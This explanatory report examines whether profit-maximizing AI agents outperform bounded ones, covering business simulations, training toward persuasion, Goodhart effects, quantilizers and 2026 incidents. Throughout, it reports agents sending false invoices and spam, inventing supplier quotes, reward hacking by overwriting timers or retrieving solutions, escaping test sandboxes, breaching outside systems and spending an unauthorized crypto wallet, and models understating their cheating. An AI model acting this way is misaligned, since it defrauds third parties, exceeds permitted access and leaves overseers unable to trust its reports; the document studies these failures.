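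Skill accounts for much larger differences in earnings than dishonesty does. Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Lying could not plausibly explain a gap that large. A company that wants its vending machine to earn more would do far better to buy a more capable model than a less scrupulous one.

The Arena results also suggest that agents can earn high profits without colluding. In July, when Opus 5 was proposing cartels, the three machines made about $17,600 in total. In September, with no cartels, they made about $26,600: $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The later models were probably better at running the business, so the comparison doesn't prove that cartels are useless, but it makes it hard to argue that restrained pricing leads to low profits.

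A cap on effort would also reduce model fees, which would offset much of the lost profit. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra earned $1,087 more, but if the deployer had to pay the fees out of the machine's profits, that lead would shrink to about $380, so the extra effort was only barely profitable in this market.

### Agents with real money

Vending-Bench gives an agent a vending machine in a good location with customers walking past. Agents that have to find their own customers have done much worse.

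In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, spent about $360 on real transactions and cost another $2,800 to run.

Some of the agents used spam and false invoices to get these results. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe instead. It billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and sent them so much spam that one recipient started a public thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once and disabled the accounts.

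One of the third parties who received the invoices and spam complained publicly within three days, far sooner than a court would have acted. But blocking Qwen's email, the response that restrained it, also pushed it toward something worse. A maximizing agent that loses one channel still has reason to try another, so defection may not limit itself if a penalty blocks only one tactic.

Not all of the agents were reckless. Almost all of them slept for most of the experiment, and one, Meta's Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Telling an agent to maximize doesn't guarantee that it will try hard, so a company that deploys one may get neither the expected profits nor the expected misconduct.

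Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a larger experiment of the same kind. Each model invents several businesses and runs them on the open internet, and the model with the highest profit wins. All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Business | Builder of the model | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit Volume | OpenAI | 0 | −$18 |
| Shack Atlas | OpenAI | 0 | −$30 |
| Nolan Drawing Office | OpenAI | 0 | −$64 |
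| Jolly Take | OpenAI | 0 | −$81 |
| Gathered Portrait | OpenAI | 0 | −$254 |
| Tacky & Bright | Anthropic | 0 | −$95 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | Anthropic | 1 | −$104 |
| Rescheck Desk | Anthropic | 4 | −$134 |
| Santa Picked Up | Anthropic | 4 | −$177 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | Anthropic | 2 | −$503 |
| Pine & Crew | Google | 0 | −$130 |
| ClearLoad | Google | 1 | −$265 |
| Hearthwish | Google | 0 | −$273 |
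| Giltpost | Google | 0 | −$303 |
| DayRun Print | Google | 0 | −$311 |

AI agents that started with $1,000 each and ran for 77 hours lost money on average, according to *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) from SnipVote, a news digest whose summaries are written by language models. OpenAI's model lost an average of $89 per business, Anthropic's $203 and Google's $256. SnipVote reports that OpenAI's model lost the least because it avoided spending on advertising, and that Anthropic's brought in $698 in revenue.

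If the $698 is right, the five Anthropic businesses must have spent about $1,700 in total, while the five OpenAI businesses spent about $450 and sold nothing. The extra $1,260 or so of spending brought in $698, or about 55 cents per dollar, so the agents that did the least lost less. All fifteen businesses did worse than if their owners had left the money in the bank.

The businesses might still have succeeded in the long run, since most new shops lose money in their first 77 hours and advertising may bring in customers later. But Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent of $7,500 a month accounts for about $30,000 of that.

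Luna was an extremely lenient boss, so ruthlessness did not cause its losses. It was told to build a profitable business, a less open-ended goal than making as much money as possible. It approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It never objected when employees were late, which happened 27 times. A harder manager might have lost less money, but a more competent one could have arranged cover for the absent staff without being harsh.

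So far, there is little sign outside simulations that maximizing agents earn enough to force rivals to copy them. This may change quickly, since the best balance on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $820 a month. But the simulation leaves out the hardest part of a real business, finding people who want to buy something.

### What happens when a model learns from winning

A company can also create a maximizing agent through training. If it keeps adjusting its model toward whatever sells best, the model may learn to deceive customers even though nobody asked it to.

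El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same method for sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts.

In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for a real product from Amazon's electronics category, based on the product's description. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In the election task, the model wrote campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and in the social media task it wrote posts from news articles.

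They used two training methods. With *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns only to reproduce the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it. If a is the product description and m_y is the winning output, training minimizes

−log π(m_y | a),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to that output. With *text feedback*, the model must also predict what each of the twenty customers thought. If t_i is the written reaction of customer i to the pitches m_1 and m_2, this adds the term

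−Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2).

The idea is that the customers' thoughts reveal which part of a pitch worked, whereas a vote reveals only which pitch won.

El and Zou then had the trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. Separately, GPT-4o compared every message with its source and flagged false claims. The table gives the share of messages with misrepresentation in the sales task and with disinformation in the other two.

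| Task | Model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | False claims before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
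| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
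| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

Training made the models more persuasive in every case, though only barely for Qwen in sales. False claims became more common in ten of the twelve cases, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts.

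The increases were often subtle. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the article had said at least 78.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points in a run that raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from a run with a smaller gain of 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines one model's gain in votes with the other's disinformation. Relative increases also sound large when the starting rate is tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% in one run, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches out of 1,024.

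### Did the false claims win the customers?

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains in performance and increases in harmful behavior in eight of ten comparisons. Each comparison includes only two trained versions of one model, so the correlations are weak evidence by themselves. More importantly, false claims were too rare to explain most of the gains.

After text feedback in the sales task, Llama won 55.9% of the time, and 2.6% of its pitches contained misrepresentation. Even if all of those pitches won, the rest must have won about 55% of the time, so most of the improvement would remain without them. GPT-4o may have missed some false claims, but it would have had to miss a great many to change this conclusion. In the social media task, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

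A company might therefore keep nearly all the benefit of such training and discard the harm, for instance by checking each pitch against the product description and deleting those with false claims. Deception in these models seems to be mostly a by-product of learning to persuade, and only a small part of how they win. But a company with no incentive to check would still spread the false claims. In the terms used earlier, G is large and H is a side effect that the company could avoid cheaply but has no reason to.

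To check the simulated customers against real people, El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost identical to the simulated result. This is good evidence that training made the descriptions more persuasive to real people.

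But nobody in the experiment bought anything. A real customer who ordered the watch case would discover that it was not silicone, and might return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller in future. None of this could affect the training, which rewarded the pitch at the moment of choice. A company that trained its model on sales after returns, or on whether customers came back, might find that false claims lose money.

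The same correction is less likely in the other two tasks. A voter who believes a false claim about a candidate can't take back the vote, and most readers will never learn that a post exaggerated a death toll. Training on audience approval should therefore be more dangerous where the audience never learns it was misled, or where the harm falls on third parties.

### One model, two instructions

No experiment so far has measured the advantage of maximizing directly, by giving the same model a maximizing instruction and a bounded one in the same market and comparing what it earns. The coffee simulation came closest, but its two prompts differed in more than the stopping point. The study of a model's judgments under different objectives measured conduct rather than earnings. TechRepublic mentions another test of conduct, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce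 others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested.

Comparing maximizing and restrained agents directly in the current Vending-Bench would be of little use. If the owner told GPT-6 Astra to stop once it had $9,000, it would finish about $6,500 behind the uncapped version, because nothing the uncapped version does to earn the rest has any consequences. Likewise, a rule against lying could only remove options, because the agent's victims never retaliate.

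The comparison would be informative if customers and suppliers could respond to the agent's behavior. Customers would need to remember whether the agent had refunded them and buy elsewhere if it had not. Suppliers would need to share information, so that an agent that invented a quote on day 6 might face worse terms on day 60. Researchers could then raise the chance that victims find out until the capped or honest version earns more than the maximizing one. That threshold would give an estimate of how large r has to be before defection stops being profitable.

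## Can maximizing too hard defeat the company that does it?

A maximizing agent can lose its deployer money even if no customer, supplier or court responds, because it may keep optimizing its proxy past the point where the company gains. That loss is part of D in the condition G > D + rH. If D grows fast enough as the agent pushes harder, defection is self-limiting even without outside punishment.

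This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Why a proxy comes apart from its target

Suppose the owner of the snack shop tells the agent to sell as many items as possible. In an ordinary month, sales are a good proxy for profit because the shop makes more profit when it sells more. But an agent that keeps cutting prices to raise sales will eventually sell below cost, and then every extra sale loses money. Sales and profit rose together only within the range of prices the owner had seen before. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds, call this one *extremal*.

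Noise in the proxy causes a milder problem, *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose the agent picks the supplier with the best reviews, and the reviews reflect quality X plus luck Z. If both follow a bell curve, then on average a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of a supplier's lead in reviews is a real lead in quality, or half when quality and luck vary equally. The agent gains less than the lead in reviews, but better-reviewed suppliers are still better on average, so this kind of noise never turns the gain into a loss.

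In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal rise together because something else causes both. Hot days bring the shop long queues and high profits, but an agent that lengthened the queue by serving slowly would not raise profits. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the agent manipulates the measure itself, as the coffee roasters did with their sham trades.

### How far an AI can push a proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how fast a proxy fails as it is optimized. Their proxy was a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and is used to train chatbots. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They optimized answers to score well on the small models and checked the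 results with the large one.

They used two methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far either method had moved the model's behavior, they used the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

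R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α is the gain the method would deliver if the proxy never failed, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The starting model scores zero.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, the true reward under best-of-n sampling is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, falls back to 0.75 at d = 3 and reaches zero at d = 4. Beyond that, the optimized system is worse than the one the company started with. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. The best of 6 answers gives a reward of about 0.75, the best of 150 gives the maximum, the best of 22,000 gives 0.75 again, and the best of about 24 million gives zero.

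With the same constants, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = 20 and returns to zero at d = 55. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so distances for the two methods are not comparable. The formula breaks down near d = 0, where its slope goes to infinity.

If these numbers described a market, a restrained company that picked the best of 6 answers would earn 0.75. A defector would earn more by picking from anywhere between 6 and 22,000 answers, and less beyond that. Overoptimization therefore limits how much a company gains by optimizing harder, but a defector that can see its true results will stop near the peak. A defector would lose to its restrained rival only if it went far past the peak without noticing.

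Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with 60,000 and found that the prediction held. They also found that larger reward models and more reward-model training data reduced the damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

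A company can also push further by retraining the reward model on fresh feedback as it goes. If it does this k times, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the example, four rounds would raise the peak reward from about 5 to about 20 and move the peak from d = 20 to d = 80. This assumes that the constants stay the same from one round to the next, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

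Fresh feedback also determines how much there is to gain in the first place. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the company allows. The law fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. To double the gain, a company would have to quadruple K and raise M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. If it raises K alone, it soon gains nothing and risks overoptimization. A shop that knows its customers only from a few thousand sales would have little use for an agent that optimizes much harder against that record.

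### When rare, extreme errors dominate

Developers often limit overoptimization by penalizing a model for moving far from its starting behavior. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and consider how often X is extremely large. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the bell curve.

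Suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. If the model learns to produce them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. It can get the same 10 points with a smaller KL divergence, about 0.00015, by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs. If the error instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

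A heavy-tailed error lets the score rise without limit while the penalty shrinks to zero and the true value stays the same. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty instead raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a tiny gain for so large a divergence. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. An accounting figure could plausibly be one, since an agent can write any number on a sham invoice. A shop agent that behaved normally 99 days out of 100 and booked one huge false sale on the remaining day would look almost unchanged on average.

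A bounded reward prevents the problem. If the owner credits the agent with at most $500 of sales a day, a false sale of $1 million earns it no more than an excellent day of real sales. Using bounded agents is therefore in a company's own interest when its measure of success is easy to inflate. Requiring the agent to exceed a high threshold works less well. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error in the measure is sufficiently heavy-tailed, picking at random among the outcomes above a very high threshold yields no more true value than the starting model.

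### How often current models game their tasks

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing what its designer wanted. Most of the evidence comes from programming and security tests, which usually use a hidden set of checks to measure whether the designer's goal was met.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 reward hacking in about 1 to 2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case, o3 overwrote the functions that timed its program, so that the program appeared to run extremely fast.

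Later tests cover more models, and their results vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives each model's cheating rate. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's test of whether models take shortcuts. The security company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

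| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI, security exercises | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench, in IT Brew | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan, in Fakti | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The tests define cheating differently, so scores can't be compared across rows. Opus 5.5, for example, scores 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. But both tests rank Grok and Gemini models far behind it, which suggests the gaps between builders are real. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's results, and that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself.

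Reward hacking rates rise sharply with difficulty. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard programming problems, leading agents tend to find an existing answer instead of working one out. If the project's files don't contain the solution, they search the rest of the computer for it. Rogero (2026) collects other examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. Cursor, which makes coding software, used an AI auditor to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems, and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful runs.

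The 63% figure should worry a company that chooses agents by their test scores. Its own problems usually have no published solution to retrieve, so it may be paying for skill that the agent doesn't have. The problem also occurs in real work. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce classed nearly 2% of a collection of coding sessions as severe cases of overstating success or evading oversight. A company with 1,000 similar sessions a week could expect almost 20 such cases.

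Telling the agent to behave did little to stop reward hacking in a 2025 METR test. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for only the methods the designer intended. These differences may be due to chance, but hacking was common with every prompt. Long tasks may make the problem worse. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran three models through 20 long series of games each and found that a model that hacked once almost certainly hacked again. Two other models never hacked in that setting.

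### Quantilizers and the price of a bound

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an agent that limits how hard it optimizes. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this agent, called a *quantilizer*, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1%.

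This limits how much harm it can do, even harm that nobody thought to measure. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the ordinary distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away the rest of the distribution makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If an action does harm c(a), which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = C/q,

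where C is the expected harm of an ordinary action. If C is $10 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1,000.

A 0.01-quantilizer's expected harm reaches $1,000 only in the worst case, where all the harm comes from actions that rank in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to rank, it stays at $10. A maximizer's expected harm has no such limit. Suppose a person would choose a certain fraud once in a million times, and it does $10 million of damage. That fraud adds $10 to C, the expected harm of a person's choice. A 0.01-quantilizer commits it at most once in 10,000 choices, so the expected damage is at most $1,000 per choice. A maximizer that ranks the fraud first commits it every time.

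The drawback is that the quantilizer gives up the best actions. Suppose the profits from ordinary business plans follow a bell curve with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000.

| q | Expected profit | Upper limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary choice) | $5,000 | $10 |
| 0.1 | $6,755 | $100 |
| 0.01 | $7,665 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $8,367 | $10,000 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less profit than the last but multiplies the limit on harm by ten. A company that had to pay for all of the worst-case harm would do best with q at about 0.03. If it had to pay for only 5%, it would choose about 0.002 and could do about 15 times as much damage. If it paid for none, it would have no reason to use a quantilizer, because it would be giving up profit only to protect others.

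The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary distribution, so an agent that imitates dishonest traders will be dishonest too. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the agent makes a fresh choice each day, a particular sequence of three choices can become a million (100³) times as likely as it was among ordinary actions, and harm that builds up over the sequence can exceed the bound. However, a quantilizer avoids one weakness of Armstrong's satisficer, because it will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if people rarely do.

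Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the idea on three simple control tasks and games. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks, but in two they did somewhat worse than an agent that copied the human demonstrations. These are toy problems, and the quantilizers only approximated the ones in the theory.

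### When overoptimization restrains a defector

Overoptimization hurts a company when its agent's proxy departs from the company's profit. The simulated agent that maximized volume at a loss is a clear example. Similarly, a software company whose agent passes the tests by finding the answers ends up with a program that doesn't work. Companies that defect this way lose to bounded rivals even if r is zero.

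The vending machine's bank balance, by contrast, is very close to what its owner wants. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to pay it because "every dollar counts". The customer lost $3.50 and the owner gained it, so the proxy didn't fail from the owner's point of view. Gao and colleagues' curve would turn down only if it measured the welfare of everyone involved, which the owner's accounts do not.

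Companies also have a strong reason to fix targets that hurt them. The shop owner who finds the agent selling below cost will switch its target from sales to profit, and later perhaps to profit after returns. The owner has no such reason to fix a target that harms the café next door. Over time, competition should remove the overoptimization that damages deployers and leave the kind that damages others. When customers ask for refunds or stop buying, though, a better measure of profit will include that loss, and the agent will have a reason to avoid causing it.

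Some companies will fail to notice in time, perhaps because they rely on the agent's own reports. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. A defector with a weak accounting system may therefore be far past the peak of the curve before it finds out. This does restrain companies, but only those that measure badly.

### Do better models remove the brake?

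If more capable models follow their deployers' wishes more closely, D should shrink, and so should one reason for restraint. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but it used a fixed benchmark that stronger models find easier. Rogero cites one study with the same pattern across models and two in which more capable models generally hacked more, each with one company's models as the exception. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that training methods shape cheating as much as ability does. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model overoptimized no more than a smaller one against the same proxy, but they tested only two sizes and cautioned that the pattern could break once models could manipulate the proxy deliberately.

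The newest models seem to misbehave less. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had set a poor standard, with the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the longest tasks Sol could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

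A lower rate of cheating does not guarantee less damage. AISI points out that capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. If the rate halves while the average damage triples, the deployer's expected loss rises by half. The rate is also hard to measure. OpenAI says its results are limited by the model's awareness of being tested, and METR warned that much better behavior in future models could mean they had learned to avoid detection.

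Loyalty to the deployer also doesn't imply honesty toward anyone else. Opus 5.5 has the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench and one of the lowest in Gray Swan's tests, yet in the vending simulation it invented prices to get discounts from suppliers. Grok 4.7 hacked in 50.9% of Gray Swan's scenarios and still finished its simulated year with more money than Opus 5.5, perhaps because a bank balance is harder to fake than a test result. A company that wanted to defect would look for a model that did its assigned work and was willing to deceive suppliers, and overoptimization would only weakly restrain that company.

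## What have agent failures cost the companies behind them?

Test scores measure how often agents cut corners, but not what this costs the companies that rely on them. Most of the cost so far comes from agents that do a job badly or unreliably. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and other AI laboratories also got into outside organizations' computer systems without permission. The consequences for OpenAI are the most fully documented example so far of what a serious agent failure costs the company behind it.

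### Agents that work half the time

The consultancy McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers reported on their own companies, the two figures may cover different companies, and projects that began this year may pay off later. But if agents quickly brought large profits, the share reporting an effect on profit should have risen too.

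In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, and apologized to the staff. Their union had argued that calls were increasing. The bot was simpler than an agent that works alone for hours. The research company Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits and weak risk controls.

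Agents fail most often on long tasks. METR estimated in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person almost five hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take less than half an hour. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but a company that needs an 80% success rate still has to give them shorter tasks than the ones they complete half the time.

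Suppose a job takes a skilled worker five hours and costs $300. An agent can do it for $10, but each unnoticed failure costs the company $1,000 to fix. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average cost is $510 a job, so the worker is cheaper. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls to $210. If the company also pays someone $60 to check each result and reruns the failures, a finished job costs an average of $140 even at a 50% success rate, provided the checker catches every failure. An agent that hides its failures makes them harder to catch.

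Unreliability lowers the return on both bounded and maximizing agents, so on its own it has little effect on A(t), the defector's lead over a restrained company. It hurts the defector more only if the defector gives its agents longer jobs, more money or less supervision. That is plausible, because an agent that never stops lacks the natural chance for review that comes when an agent stops after each half-hour task.

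### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days.

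Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the reference solutions to their test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, this was a form of reward hacking in which the answers happened to be on a third party's computers.

More cases came to light as OpenAI and others searched. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had traced agent activity to 12 more websites. Those agents had permission to use the web, so they had not needed to escape. By September 25, OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations. Those affected included the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to press reports cited in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI had soon notified more than 100 organizations, according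 to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

Some smaller cases look more like ordinary business. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI system that graded its work marked some of the responses correct, so OpenAI may have been rewarding the behavior it wanted to prevent.

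Most of these incidents happened in training and testing, so they are only indirect evidence of the risk to companies that deploy agents. They may overstate that risk, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its hacking tests and a shop agent has no reference solutions to look for. In other ways they understate it, because a deployed agent often has access to the internet, customer data and money from its first day, and most deployers lack a research laboratory's staff to search the logs afterwards.

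OpenAI was not a defector either, because its main rivals were not holding back. Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar incidents, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. The OpenAI case is mainly useful for measuring r, the fraction of the harm a company does to others that comes back to it.

### What OpenAI has paid so far

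| Item | What happened | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | Two weeks in August, with the largest planned run on hold until August 28; a wider pause in September | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the October release | Not disclosed |
| Log review | Search of about 50 petabytes of records | More than $500,000 a day |
| Australia | Apology, local taskforce and a hearing in Sydney | Not disclosed |
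| US federal inquiries | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Senate | Not disclosed |
| California's lawsuit | Filed November 16; no ruling yet | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus any court orders |

Only the log review has a published cost. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) puts it at more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI expects the work to take months. Six months at that rate would cost about $90 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter alone (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026).

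The pauses probably cost more, because an idle training run ties up expensive computers and delays the next product. In August, OpenAI took a two-week pause from training its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On September 20, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring noticed within minutes, but California alleges that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

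At the end of September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* also reports the cancelled release, and the launch of a cheaper model soon afterwards. The cancellation left only a short gap in OpenAI's releases, and GPT-6.2 followed before the end of November.

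But even a short delay can be expensive for a company of this size. OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below plan. That is a shortfall of roughly $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. If the incidents caused even a tenth of it, through the pauses and the shelved release, they cost OpenAI $100 million a month in revenue, almost seven times as much as the log review. Nobody outside the company can tell what the true share is, and it could be zero or a half.

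Forlini reports that OpenAI has also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such activity. These restrictions resemble the hard limits that define a bounded agent, and OpenAI adopted them at its own expense before any court ordered it to. Its rivals may bear some of the cost too, since they have also had to tighten their tests.

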